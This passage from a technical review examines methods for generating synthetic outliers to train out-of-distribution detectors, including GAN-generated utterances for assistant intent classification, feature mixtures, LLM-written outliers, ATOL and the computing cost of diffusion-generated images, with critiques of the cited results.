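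Text is also discrete. An image method can follow a gradient and change a pixel slightly, but a sentence is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces a whole token. A network represents each token as a vector, but a small change to that vector usually gives one that matches no token.

The simplest method is to replace words at random. Zheng and colleagues tried this as a baseline, replacing each word with a probability of one half. If a single word identifies the intent, it remains in half of the altered copies.

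### A generator of unclear requests

The main method of Zheng and colleagues trains a GAN on latent codes, which are continuous, and turns the codes into sentences afterwards. It has four parts:

1. An encoder turns a real utterance into a latent code. A decoder reconstructs the utterance from the code after the addition of Gaussian noise, which makes nearby codes decode to similar text.
2. A generator turns random numbers into a fake code, while a discriminator learns to separate fake codes from real ones.
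3. The decoder turns the fake code into a sentence.
4. An auxiliary classifier, trained on reconstructed utterances and their intents, predicts the intent of the new sentence. The generator learns to raise the entropy of this prediction, which is highest when all intents are equally probable.

The discriminator thus keeps the sentences close to real requests, while the auxiliary classifier pushes them away from any particular intent.

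The last step needs a gradient that runs from the auxiliary classifier back to the generator, but picking a word is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient. Zheng and colleagues therefore use "soft" tokens, which are averages of word vectors weighted by the decoder's probabilities. If the decoder gives "card" a probability of 0.7 and "phone" 0.3, the auxiliary classifier receives

0.7 × vector for "card" + 0.3 × vector for "phone"

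During training, the temperature falls from 1 towards 0, which sharpens the probabilities. At 0.5, the weights become 0.84 and 0.16. Near 0, the average is almost exactly the vector for "card".

The final intent classifier then trains on real and generated utterances with the loss

loss = classification loss on ID utterances − mean entropy of the output on generated utterances

This has the same aim as outlier exposure.

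The English experiments used CLINC150, a dataset of requests with 150 intents and a separate set of out-of-scope queries. Samples from the generator include "Please obtain French", "How can make my phone get" and "I'd like to include the email my my dinner". Zheng and colleagues describe the generator as combining phrases grammatically, but the last two samples are ungrammatical. Another sample, "What meetings can I schedule there", is grammatical but sounds like a calendar request that the assistant may well support.

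A second version also trains the autoencoder and discriminator on unlabelled in-scope and out-of-scope utterances. Its samples contain phrases from out-of-scope requests, as in "How do you divided for pork".

Zheng and colleagues also tested Chinese requests to Samsung's assistant, Bixby. They held out 310 of Bixby's 1,310 intents as OOD, and used a third set of chit-chat and nonsense from user logs. ODIN in the table is a post-hoc score that adjusts the softmax with a temperature and slightly perturbs the input. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

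| Training outliers | CLINC150 | Unsupported Bixby requests | Chit-chat to Bixby |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, softmax score | 92.9 / 39.7 | 72.7 / 77.8 | 88.4 / 52.3 |
| None, ODIN score | 95.1 / 26.0 | 72.9 / 77.6 | 90.3 / 37.9 |
| Utterances with random words replaced | 94.0 / 34.0 | 73.2 / 77.9 | 96.3 / 19.2 |
| Unlabelled utterances | 93.5 / 33.2 | 33.7 / 96.4 | 92.8 / 38.4 |
| Generated sentences | 95.4 / 25.0 | 73.8 / 76.2 | 98.5 / 7.7 |
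| Generated sentences, generator also trained on unlabelled utterances | 95.8 / 23.7 | 75.9 / 71.7 | 98.6 / 7.6 |

Generated sentences helped most with chit-chat, where they reduced FPR95 by almost 45 percentage points. They reduced it by only 1.6 points for unsupported Bixby requests, even though the method aims to produce sentences that resemble supported requests. This may be because the samples are garbled mixtures of phrases, which have more in common with nonsense than with a clear request for a missing feature. The Bixby test is also especially hard because the classifier predicts one of 67 broad domains, and a held-out intent may belong to one of them. On CLINC150, ODIN, which needs no retraining, came within about one point of the generator's FPR95.

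Using the unlabelled utterances directly as outliers reduced AUROC on the unsupported Bixby requests to well below chance, presumably because many of the utterances were supported requests. Using them only to help train the generator improved detection.

Soft tokens were essential: when Zheng and colleagues replaced them with a policy gradient, which estimates the gradient from sampled sentences, FPR95 on CLINC150 rose from 25.0% to 39.2%, about the level of ordinary training. They also tested an older GAN that generates feature vectors and uses its discriminator as the detector. Its AUROC on CLINC150 was 52.2%, close to chance. Kong and Ramanan got far better results from a similar design for images, but they used real outliers to choose the discriminator.

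### Mixing the features of two requests

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, avoid generating words altogether. Their method uses BERT, a pretrained language model that turns each utterance into a vector of 768 numbers. It picks two utterances with different intents and mixes their vectors:

outlier = θ × h₁ + (1 − θ) × h₂

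where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. The result is a virtual outlier. As in PROSER, which blends images at an earlier layer, a θ near 0 or 1 gives an outlier almost identical to a real example. Zhan and colleagues consider these the "harder" outliers, which could help to train a sharper classifier.

A mixture lies on the straight line between two training vectors, so mixtures can fill the gaps between intents but can't reach beyond the outer edge of all the intents taken together. To cover that outer region, Zhan and colleagues add real auxiliary outliers, which they call open-domain sentences, from a pool of about half a million sentences in a question-answering dataset and two collections of reviews. Each training batch has roughly 100 ID utterances, 100 open-domain sentences and 400 mixtures. The classifier assigns both kinds of outlier to an extra class, so it needs no threshold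 at test time.

In the tests, they treated 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known, and the rest, along with the dataset's own out-of-scope queries, as unknown. They measured F1 on the unknown class, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected utterances that are out of scope) and recall (the share of out-of-scope utterances that the classifier rejects). The method in the first row below trains a classifier without outliers, then uses a separate algorithm to flag vectors in sparse regions.

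| Training outliers | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, separate outlier detector | 83.0 | 84.2 | 83.1 |
| Open-domain sentences | 36.9 | 28.8 | 48.3 |
| Mixtures | 87.8 | 85.0 | 80.4 |
| Both | 92.4 | 90.3 | 86.3 |

Mixtures were much more useful than open-domain sentences, and the two together worked best. Open-domain sentences are probably too easy to recognise as out of scope, since a restaurant review looks nothing like a request to an assistant. With 75% of the intents known, mixtures alone did worse than the separate detector.

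The F1 scores with 25% of classes known look better than they are. About 80% of the test utterances in that setting are out of scope, so a system that rejected everything would score 88.9%, slightly more than the classifier trained on mixtures alone. With 75% known, rejecting everything would score only about 58%, so those results are more informative.

The source of the open-domain sentences made little difference. Replacing them with customers' questions to a bank raised accuracy on CLINC150 by about one point when 25% of the intents were known and lowered it by about one point when 50% or 75% were known. CLINC150 includes requests about bills and credit scores, so some bank questions may have matched known intents, and more would match as the number of known intents grew.

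Zhan and colleagues also varied the number of mixtures on Banking, a dataset of 77 closely related banking intents. Accuracy was stable over a wide range but fell sharply at 5,000 mixtures for every 100 ID utterances. They suspect this happened because some mixtures fall inside known intents. Some may well do so, but the proportion should be the same for 400 mixtures as for 5,000. Adding mixtures does increase their total weight in the loss, and with 50 times as many mixtures as real utterances, the classifier may learn to reject too much.

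### Feature mixtures in DROID

*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two kinds of outlier but different encoders. These are the general-purpose Universal Sentence Encoder and TSDAE, which learns from damaged copies of unlabelled sentences and can therefore adapt to the kind of text the system will receive. Both stay fixed while a small network of 1.5 million parameters learns to combine and classify their vectors. Each pass through the training data includes 500 mixtures and 500 open-domain questions, a 1:1 ratio, whereas Zhan and colleagues used 4:1. At test time, DROID also rejects any utterance whose highest probability is below 0.7.

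The table compares it with the method of Zhan and colleagues and with DA-ADB, which learns a boundary around each intent without using outliers. The StackOverflow dataset contains programming questions. Each cell gives F1 on known intents, then F1 on the unknown class, both averaged over the three proportions of intents treated as known.

| Method | CLINC150 | Banking | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|
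| Zhan and colleagues | 80.8 / 84.7 | 76.9 / 71.7 | 67.4 / 49.7 |
| DA-ADB | 84.5 / 89.8 | 80.5 / 79.3 | 85.1 / 85.4 |
| DROID | 93.7 / 95.9 | 87.4 / 94.1 | 87.8 / 93.8 |

The outliers may contribute little to these large gains. Rashwan and colleagues varied the number of outliers from 10 to 1,000 of each kind, and even with very few, F1 on the unknown class was typically between 95% and 98% on CLINC150 and Banking. They conclude that mixtures are particularly effective at tightening the boundary around known intents, but the experiment changed the numbers of mixtures and open-domain questions together, so it can't separate their effects.

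The encoder had a much clearer effect. With 25% of the Banking intents known and the same outliers, F1 on known intents was 90.8% with TSDAE adapted to CLINC150 text and 65.6% without that adaptation. F1 on the unknown class fell less, from 95.6% to 89.8%.

The Banking and StackOverflow tests also include the 1,200 out-of-scope queries from CLINC150, so their F1 scores aren't directly comparable with scores measured without those queries. For Banking with 75% of intents known, the added queries raise the F1 score for rejecting everything from about 40% to 63%. In this setting, Rashwan and colleagues report 59.9% for the method of Zhan and colleagues, who measured 60.7% without the extra queries. Because these scores are so close, Rashwan and colleagues' comparison with that method may rest on different test sets.

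Tuning the threshold also requires some outliers, although Rashwan and colleagues say they tuned it only on ID data. In one description, they pick the threshold with the highest accuracy on known intents. That would always favour the lowest threshold, because rejecting a known request is always an error. A value of 0.7 makes more sense under their other description, in which the validation set includes 221 open-domain sentences.

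### Leaving the right answer off the list

A classifier can also learn to reject out-of-scope requests from real requests alone if the training changes the intent options instead of the sentence. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) does this in a two-stage system. A small classifier handles the utterances it classifies with high confidence. It sends each of the others to a large language model with descriptions of the three intents the classifier ranks as most likely, and the language model either picks one or labels the utterance out of scope.

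Zaera and colleagues turn each selected utterance into two training examples for the language model. The first pairs the utterance with the classifier's three candidate intents, and the answer is the correct intent. The second pairs it with three intents drawn at random from all the others, and the answer is "out of scope". For example, "I've lost my bank card" might be paired with descriptions of balances, exchange rates and mortgages. Five utterances per intent are enough, and nobody has to write or collect outliers.

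The "out of scope" label is correct as long as the intents don't overlap. If a bank had separate intents for lost cards and blocked cards, a list without the lost-card intent might still contain a reasonable answer to a question about a lost card. The random lists are also easier than those the model receives in use. If a customer asks about a lost library card, the model will receive a list of the closest card intents, whereas a random list will usually contain unrelated ones.

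Zaera and colleagues tested the approach on 6,492 real utterances from a deployed system with 42 intents. When the language model handled every utterance, fine-tuning raised recall on out-of-scope utterances from 40.3% to 69.8% and accuracy on in-scope ones from 76.8% to 85.6%. Precision stayed near 51%, so about half of the rejected utterances were in scope. Some of the gain came from the ordinary training examples, and the experiment doesn't show how much came from the lists with a missing answer.

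Fine-tuning lowered in-scope accuracy on three public datasets, by 0.2 points for a fitness retailer, 6.3 for a mattress shop and 5.2 for an online gaming company. Zaera and colleagues suggest that such a drop is more likely when the first classifier is weak.

### Outliers written by a language model

Unlike the generator of Zheng and colleagues, a large language model can produce fluent sentences on any subject. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B Instruct to write outliers for two classifiers. One separates toxic from harmless comments on news sites, using the Civil Comments dataset. The other classifies a chatbot's answers to questions about lying, cheating and other non-violent unethical behaviour, using part of BeaverTails. They did not test intent detection.

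The prompts depend on the kind of outlier. For far-OOD text, such as mathematics problems, the procedure has two stages:

1. Ask the model for ten varied problems, covering subjects from arithmetic to statistics.
2. Show it five of these problems and ask for five new ones with worked solutions.

For near-OOD text, a single prompt contains real examples from the ID data. For example, to generate film reviews, the model receives public comments labeled positive or negative and writes a review to match each one. A filter then removes texts that are invalid, too long, too short, low-quality, or repetitive.

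Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 13B to sort text into the two ID classes and a third class for outliers. They compared generated outliers with a similar number of real ones from the training split of each OOD dataset. The table gives FPR95, and its last column shows the best of four post-hoc scores on a classifier trained without outliers.

| ID data | OOD test set | Real outliers | Generated outliers | Best post-hoc score |
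|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| Civil Comments | Programming problems (MBPP) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.8 |
| Civil Comments | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.1 | 10.2 | 61.9 |
| Civil Comments | Statements about minorities (ToxiGen) | 4.8 | 12.7 | 83.8 |
| BeaverTails | Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 24.5 |
| BeaverTails | Programming problems (MBPP) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
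| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 22.0 | 55.8 | 89.7 |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 50.6 | 66.4 | 91.7 |

Generated outliers matched real ones on mathematics and programming but fell short on all four near-OOD sets. They still did far better than any post-hoc score. A binary detector trained separately from the main classifier gave similar results, which suggests that the gain comes mainly from the generated text and not from the extra class. A smaller generator, Llama 3 8B, also gave an FPR95 of zero on mathematics, but 13.6% on film reviews and 18.8% on ToxiGen.

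All of these results depend on knowing what the test will contain. Each prompt names the subject of the OOD dataset, and the mathematics prompt also asks for the final answer after four hash signs, as in GSM8K. The post-hoc scores were computed without this information. The comparison with real outliers is fair, since those come from the same datasets as the test, but it shows only that generated text can replace real text when an engineer already knows which subjects to expect.

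In one experiment, a Civil Comments detector trained on generated mathematics problems and statements about minorities had an FPR95 of zero on programming problems, which were not in its training data. This is encouraging, although programming problems resemble mathematics problems much more than they resemble news comments.

### Repetition, style and overlap

Language models often return to the same ideas. Two of the five mathematics problems in Abbas and colleagues' second-stage prompt are about a bakery that sells 250 loaves of bread a day. A filter for repetitive text may miss such pairs because the wording differs. One of the two problems is also inconsistent, since its figures for white and wholemeal bread add up to 190 loaves, but that hardly matters for training a detector to recognise mathematics. The lack of variety matters more, because an engineer who asked for requests that a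 bank can't handle might get hundreds of versions of ordering a pizza and checking the weather, and few about a lost library card.

Generated text may also have a recognisable style. Real users make typing errors and leave out words, while a language model tends to write complete, polite sentences. A classifier could learn to reject the style and still accept an unfamiliar request from a real customer. This didn't happen with mathematics, where the detector rejected every problem in GSM8K. Style may explain part of the gap on film reviews, because SST-2 consists of single sentences from reviews, while the prompt asks for whole reviews. The ToxiGen result is weaker evidence about style because that dataset is also machine-generated. An engineer can check for the problem by having the same model write in-scope requests and measuring how many the detector rejects.

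A request generated to be out of scope may be in scope. For example, a model asked for a request that a bank's chatbot can't handle might suggest raising an overdraft limit, which the chatbot may support. Listing the supported intents in the prompt should help, but only if their descriptions are complete.

The line between known classes and OOD text is unclear even in the datasets that Abbas and colleagues used. A toxic statement from ToxiGen counts as OOD, although "toxic" is one of the classifier's known classes. Of the 86 ToxiGen statements that their detector labelled toxic instead of OOD, 77 were toxic. Overlap can also reduce accuracy on the known classes. On BeaverTails, this accuracy was 83.5% when the classifier was trained without outliers. It fell to 68.9% after training on generated text about sexual content, drugs and weapons, and to 73.5% with real text on the same subjects.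 Abbas and colleagues attribute the drop with generated text to the close similarity between the known and unknown categories.

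## How can a generated outlier mislead the detector?

A generated outlier may actually belong to a known class, as when a toxic statement is treated as an outlier for a toxicity classifier. Outliers can also lie so far from the known classes that training on them hardly changes the classifier. Even well-placed outliers may carry traces of the generator, and the classifier can learn to recognise those traces instead of the unfamiliar content.

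### Unlikely for one class, typical of another

VOS doesn't check its low-likelihood draws against the other classes. Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023) object in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* that such a draw may be quite likely under another class's Gaussian. Suppose two classes lie on a line, centred at 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The farthest of 10,000 draws from the first class is typically about 4 from its centre. Half the time it falls on the second class's side, near that class's centre, where the second class's density is about 3,000 times the first's.

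Such collisions are much less likely in the 1,024-dimensional feature space of the object detectors that VOS was designed for. If the features were exactly Gaussian with a shared covariance, a random direction would almost never point towards another class, so collisions must come mostly from real features that don't follow the fitted Gaussians. Kumar and colleagues compared the log-likelihoods of known objects, background patches and synthetic outliers on PASCAL-VOC, and their density model separated the three groups much better than VOS's Gaussians did.

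The method trains a single normalizing flow on the features of all classes together, draws vectors from it and keeps the least likely. A low joint density limits the density of every class, because the joint density is the sum of the class densities weighted by class frequency. With 20 equally common classes, a joint density below δ means that each class's density is below 20δ. For a class that makes up only 0.1% of the data, the limit is 1,000δ, so the protection is weakest for rare classes.

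Isaac-Medina, Gaus and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis*, tried both kinds of sampler in an object detector that needs no class labels. The detector sorts object features into clusters, which serve as pseudo-classes, and draws outliers from either one Gaussian per cluster or a joint flow. They measured average recall, counting only unfamiliar objects that the detector both found and flagged. Replacing the Gaussians with the flow raised recall from 14.8% to 17.8% on COCO objects after training on PASCAL-VOC, but lowered it from 18.2% to 12.8% on vehicles in thermal surveillance images. Recall barely changed on guns in X-ray images (35.3% and 35.6%).

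Clustering should make collisions more common, because it can split a class such as "person" into neighbouring clusters, and an outlier at the edge of one cluster may be a typical member of the next. Using more clusters still generally improved detection, except on the thermal images, which have only three known classes. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suspect overfitting there, but collisions between clusters would have the same effect.

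### What a mistaken outlier costs

Suppose that, among the training examples that look alike to the classifier, outliers carry a share a of the total weight in the outlier exposure loss. The loss is then lowest when the classifier outputs

pₖ = (1 − a) × true probability of class k + a / K

With ten classes, the best output for "horse" on an unmistakable horse is 1 when a = 0, but 0.55 when half of the weight comes from mistaken outliers. If more than 5% of ID inputs are affected this way, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs has to drop to about 0.55. The detector then still accepts the horses, but it also accepts every unfamiliar input with a confidence above 0.55. If the threshold were instead fixed in advance at a higher value, the detector would reject the horses.

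Zheng, Wang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (2023), mixed known-class images into a set of real outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier and measured how much this harmed detection. FPR95 rose from 35.7% with no known-class images to 64.2% when they made up three quarters of the set.

One remedy is to limit how much a single bad outlier can affect training. *OVOR* (Huang, Chen and Hsu, 2024) uses NPOS outliers to train a classifier that learns new classes in stages without keeping the old images. The outliers make the classifier trained at each stage less likely to assign its own classes to inputs from other stages. The loss penalizes energies above −24 on ID features and below −3 on outliers. Huang and colleagues warn that NPOS can produce vectors that lie within the training data. If such a vector has an energy of −24, it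 is 21 below the outlier threshold. A squared loss would give it 21 times the gradient of an outlier that is 1 below the threshold, while the Huber loss, which grows linearly once the error exceeds 1, would give both the same gradient.

On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, average accuracy was 73.3% without outliers, 73.8% with the squared loss and 75.6% with the Huber loss. The squared loss therefore gained only 0.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the Huber loss. But Huang and colleagues do not report how many outliers lay within the data, and a vector can have an ID-like energy without lying there. In 768 dimensions, noise with standard deviation 1 has a length of about 28, but its component along any one class's weight vector is typically only about 1. An outlier can therefore be far from every real feature and still have almost the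 same logits as the feature it came from.

### Generated examples on both sides

More careful checking can't remove every mistake when outliers can be checked only against ID data. An average of two class embeddings may still produce a picture of a known class, and a blend of two classes may look like a third. Zheng and colleagues therefore designed ATOL to tolerate such mistakes. It generates both "ID" and "outlier" images, trains the classifier to separate them, and aligns the generated ID images with the real ones.

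ATOL starts with a GAN generator and works as follows:

1. Place one small Gaussian cluster in the latent space for each known class. Every coordinate of a cluster's centre is either 5 or −5, chosen at random.
2. Draw codes for the auxiliary ID images from the clusters, keeping only those where the density of the mixture exceeds a threshold τ. Each image takes the class label of its cluster.
3. Draw codes for the auxiliary outliers uniformly from a box, keeping only those where the density is at most τ.
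4. Fine-tune the generator so that codes far apart in the latent space give images far apart in pixel space.
5. Train the classifier on real ID images, auxiliary ID images and auxiliary outliers.

In practice, the fine-tuning in step 4 comes before any images are generated. It is necessary because two separate codes could otherwise produce the same image. The fine-tuning minimises

− mean of d(z₁, z₂) × d(G(z₁), G(z₂)) / √(mean of d(z₁, z₂)² × mean of d(G(z₁), G(z₂))²)

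where d is the distance between two points minus the average distance. This is minus the correlation between latent and image distances. The printed formula lacks the squares in the denominator, which would make it zero, since deviations from an average cancel out. A high correlation makes collisions less likely but doesn't rule them out for every pair of codes.

The classifier's loss has four parts:

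loss = classification loss on real ID images + classification loss on auxiliary ID images + λ × outlier exposure penalty on auxiliary outliers + α × alignment loss

The clusters are not fitted to the data, so images from the cluster labelled "horse" may not show horses. The alignment loss still trains the network to give these images features similar to those of real horses. It compares the features of each auxiliary ID image with those of real images, and is low when the image is most similar to real images of its assigned class. Suppose a batch contains one real horse and one real ship. If an auxiliary "horse" has a dot product of 2 with the horse and 0 with the ship, the loss is 0.13. If the two products are swapped, the loss is 2.13.

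### When the auxiliary task helps

Zheng and colleagues give two conditions. The auxiliary ID images and auxiliary outliers must not overlap, and the auxiliary ID images must have approximately the same distribution as the real ID images in the network's feature space. If both hold and the classifier's loss on the auxiliary task approaches zero, the auxiliary outliers are "reliable", meaning that their features lie outside the region that real ID images occupy. This follows because the network has separated the auxiliary outliers from the auxiliary ID images, which it places in the same region as the real ones.

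An outlier can be reliable in this sense and still show something familiar. If an auxiliary outlier is identical to a real image of a horse, no network can give the two images different features, and the conditions can't all hold. But if it only contains a recognisable horse, the network can meet the conditions by using another difference, such as a strange texture. The result also covers only the generated outliers, so tests are needed to show whether the network places real unfamiliar images outside the ID region.

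For the main comparison, Zheng and colleagues used a generator trained on the ID images for CIFAR and a pretrained one for ImageNet. All methods used the same generators. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 55.6 / 86.5 | 76.7 / 75.8 | 85.5 / 66.8 |
| Sricharan and Srivastava | 31.6 / 93.0 | 74.9 / 77.7 | 74.9 / 77.0 |
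| Vernekar and colleagues | 26.7 / 94.1 | 73.5 / 77.4 | 72.5 / 77.7 |
| ATOL | 14.7 / 97.1 | 55.2 / 87.2 | 51.8 / 85.8 |

ATOL was clearly the best of the GAN methods and also the fastest, taking 57 seconds per training epoch on CIFAR compared with 107 for Lee and colleagues' method. Its advantage over other approaches was less consistent. CSI had an FPR95 of 14.8% on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it had a higher AUROC than ATOL, at 91.2%, but a worse FPR95. Zheng and colleagues also chose ATOL's settings by detection performance on validation data, an aid that would be unavailable if nobody knew what outliers to expect.

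They then removed one component at a time. The table gives FPR95.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ATOL | 14.5 | 55.1 |
| No alignment loss | 22.3 | 74.2 |
| No distance-preserving generator | 41.1 | 82.8 |
| No latent threshold τ | 87.6 | 92.9 |

The alignment loss accounts for most of ATOL's lead on CIFAR-100. But this loss is a form of supervised contrastive learning, which can improve features by itself, and the ablation has no control that applies such a loss to real images alone.

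The collapse without the threshold τ is puzzling. The CIFAR clusters have a variance of only 0.1 in each direction, while the box is 8 units wide. Even with eight latent dimensions, fewer than one in 10,000 uniform draws would fall inside any of ten such clusters, so removing the threshold should change almost nothing. The variant presumably made the two groups overlap in some more drastic way.

ATOL outperformed the other GAN methods even when its generator had random weights, with an FPR95 of 20.8% on CIFAR-10 and 65.7% on CIFAR-100. Such a generator has not learned to draw the known classes, so it should rarely produce mistaken outliers, and part of ATOL's advantage must come from something other than tolerating them. With BigGAN, a more capable generator, FPR95 fell to 8.6% and 36.7%, which suggests that ATOL benefits from realistic images even though they are more likely to show known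 classes.

### Outliers too distant to matter

Moving outliers farther from the data avoids the known classes but can make the training task too easy. Suppose ID features lie on a line between 0 and 1, and a detector uses φ(x) = 2(x − b), which is positive for outliers. The boundary b could be at 2 or at 6. With the logistic loss from VOS, the losses are:

| Training example | Boundary at 2 | Boundary at 6 |
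|---|---|---|
| ID feature at 1 | 0.13 | 0.00005 |
| Outlier at 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.0003 |
| Outlier at 2.5 | 0.31 | 7.0 |

The distant outlier has almost no loss in either case, but the ID feature has a lower loss when the boundary is farther away. Training on these two examples therefore favours the boundary at 6, and the detector then accepts an unfamiliar input at 4. Adding the outlier at 2.5 makes training favour the nearer boundary instead.

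Kumar and colleagues saw signs of both problems in one method. When they drew more candidates from the flow and kept only the least likely, detection improved at first and then declined, which they attribute to outliers too far from the boundary. When they fixed the number of candidates at 200 and kept more of them, detection also declined. They think this happened because some of the extra vectors lay well inside the ID data.

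Isaac-Medina and colleagues also varied the number of draws per cluster from 50 to 10,000, and got the best results on PASCAL-VOC and COCO with 300. They interpret this as the number that reaches the boundary. But performance was fairly good at every setting, and if the features have 1,024 dimensions, as in VOS, increasing the draws from 300 to 10,000 moves the outliers only about 2% farther out.

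Kumar and colleagues also tried setting the likelihood directly, by moving the sampled vectors down the gradient of the flow's log-likelihood until their average log-likelihood falls to that of the least likely training feature. This avoids choosing a number of candidates, but a single odd training example can shift the target, and individual vectors can lie well inside the boundary even when the average is on it.

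Outliers can also be uninformative because they are too similar to each other. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a pretrained diffusion model may limit the variety of GOOD's images, which could leave gaps in the boundary like those the GAN methods leave.

### Recognising the generator

In most of the image methods, every ID training image is a real photograph and every outlier is generated. A classifier can then separate the two groups perfectly in training by learning to recognise generated images. It could still accept a real photograph of an unknown animal as ID, because the photograph has no traces of generation. The large effect of resizing in NCIS shows that low-level differences between real and generated images can matter.

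Visible flaws are one source of traces. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes using Stable Diffusion to insert unfamiliar objects into street photographs. Even after automatic filtering, some images had strange compositions or unrealistic details, and human curators removed others with partial objects or mismatched colours. Smaller flaws can also matter. *DeePaste* (2021) covers training images made by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. It reports that pixel artefacts along the seam strongly affect how the trained system handles real images, and it fixes this by filling the seam with an inpainting model.

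SONA, introduced in *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), guides a diffusion model to change the meaning of an ID photograph while keeping regions irrelevant to the class similar. This removes differences in background and composition, but the outliers are still generated by a diffusion model, whereas the ID images are taken with a camera.

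de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, give some evidence that networks learn more than traces. They used generated animals to extend a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. On real photographs, it scored 93.1% on a standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, against 94.8% for a network trained on real animals. However, this task required the network to tell six kinds of animal apart, and traces common to all generated animals can't do that. In outlier training, all generated objects share one label, so the traces are enough.

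Their results for outlier training were mixed. With a fine-tuning method called RPL, the false positive rate on real objects placed on roads fell from 66.3% without fine-tuning to 1.6% with generated outliers, slightly better than the 3.2% with cut-and-pasted real objects. A network that had learned only to spot generated pixels could not have done this. But on web photographs with real anomalies, the rate rose from 39.6% to 46.8% with generated outliers and fell to 18.1% with pasted ones. Traces of generation could explain that failure, as could the difference between web photographs and the training scenes.

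### The missing control

A direct test of whether the detector rejects images for being generated needs generated images of known classes, labelled as ID. They should come from the same generator as the outliers, with the same prompt style and resizing. The simpler version of the test uses these images only for evaluation, not for training. Suppose a detector trained on generated outliers accepts 95% of real dog photographs but only 40% of generated dogs, while an otherwise identical network trained without outliers accepts 90% of the generated dogs. The drop from 90% to 40% would show that outlier training had taught the detector to reject images because they were generated.

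The stronger version adds the generated dogs to the ID training data, so that being generated no longer predicts the label. If detection of real unfamiliar photographs then improves, the traces had been making detection worse. Training another network with the generated dogs but no outliers would show how much of the improvement came from having more ID images.

de Jorge and colleagues applied the first idea to their test sets. Besides unfamiliar objects, they inserted generated cars and people, so a model that flags everything synthetic makes visible mistakes. Their outlier training sets contain generated unfamiliar objects without this counterweight. They also made a training set with both generated animals and generated street classes, but used it to teach the animals as new known classes. A brief search turned up no study that ran the training version of the control on an OOD detector,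 so how much generator artefacts contribute appears to be untested.

In ATOL, the same generator produces the auxiliary ID images and the outliers, so the classifier can't succeed on the auxiliary task merely by detecting that an image is generated. But the auxiliary ID images are not pictures of the known classes, and they vary very little within each class. With the CIFAR settings, two codes from the same cluster are typically 6% as far apart as codes from different clusters, and the generator is trained to preserve these relative distances. The classifier could therefore memorise one rough template per class and treat every other generated image as an outlier. Zheng and colleagues did not test a version that keeps the auxiliary outliers but drops the auxiliary ID images, which would have shown what the generated ID data contributes.

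## Are realistic outlier images worth their cost?

Generated images can contain traces of the generator that mislead a detector, and they take far more computing time to produce than vectors drawn from feature space. The most direct evidence on whether they are worth using comes from Du and colleagues' paper on Dream-OOD, which uses Stable Diffusion to turn low-density vectors into images. They compared Dream-OOD with VOS, NPOS and the GAN method of Lee and colleagues on the same network, and reported how long each one took.

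### Time and storage

Drawing vectors usually adds little to the training time. On ImageNet-100, Tao and colleagues needed 30.0 minutes to train with VOS and 30.8 with NPOS. Training was this short because they fine-tuned only the last two blocks of CLIP, for 20 epochs. Du and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, from scratch, which took about 8.2 hours both without outliers and with VOS, 8.4 with NPOS and 13.4 with the GAN.

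Dream-OOD took about 26.8 hours in total: 8.2 to train the image encoder, 10.1 to generate 100,000 images with Stable Diffusion v1.4, and 8.5 to train the classifier on them. An engineer can reuse the images to train another classifier, which takes about 8.5 hours each time. VOS has to draw new outliers for every classifier because its outliers depend on the features of the network being trained.

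These hours understate the total computing time if several graphics processors (GPUs) ran at once. Du and colleagues used Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards but don't say how many. In *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, Gao, He and Pu (2024) report that the same generator took about half an hour to make 300 outliers on one V100 card, or 6 seconds each. At that rate, 100,000 would take 167 GPU-hours, so Du and colleagues probably used many cards. For NCIS, finding the prompt vectors for CIFAR-100 took 104 GPU-hours on faster A100 cards before any images were generated. The GPU-hour figures were calculated for this report and don't appear in the papers.

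Liao and colleagues retimed Dream-OOD at 16.7 hours, the same as their own method, BOOD. Generation took 7.5 hours and the encoder only 0.6. On CIFAR-100, BOOD's images filled 11.7 GB, about 76 times the size of the uncompressed training set. The vectors used to generate them took up 7.32 MB, the size of 2,500 vectors of 768 numbers, and BOOD selects 5% of the training images, which is also 2,500. Each vector therefore seems to have produced about 40 images from different starting noise, so the collection may be less varied than its size suggests.

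Gao and colleagues, who developed GOOD, generated only about a fifth as many images. They estimate that GOOD takes about as much computation in total as the earlier methods, or less, even though its sampler also has to run the classifier forwards and backwards.

Feature-space methods can be slow too. In Gao, He and Pu's tests on CIFAR-100, ordinary training took 2.4 hours and VOS took 12.6. GCOS also slows down when there are many classes. Karzanov and Detyniecki count about 1,600 batches in an epoch of ImageNet-100. Interpolating between their timings for 10 and 1,000 classes gives about 0.37 seconds per batch for 100 classes, which would add 16 hours over 100 epochs on one card. This is a tenth of the estimated time for generating Dream-OOD's images, but with GCOS the 16 hours would recur for every new classifier.

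### Results on a shared network

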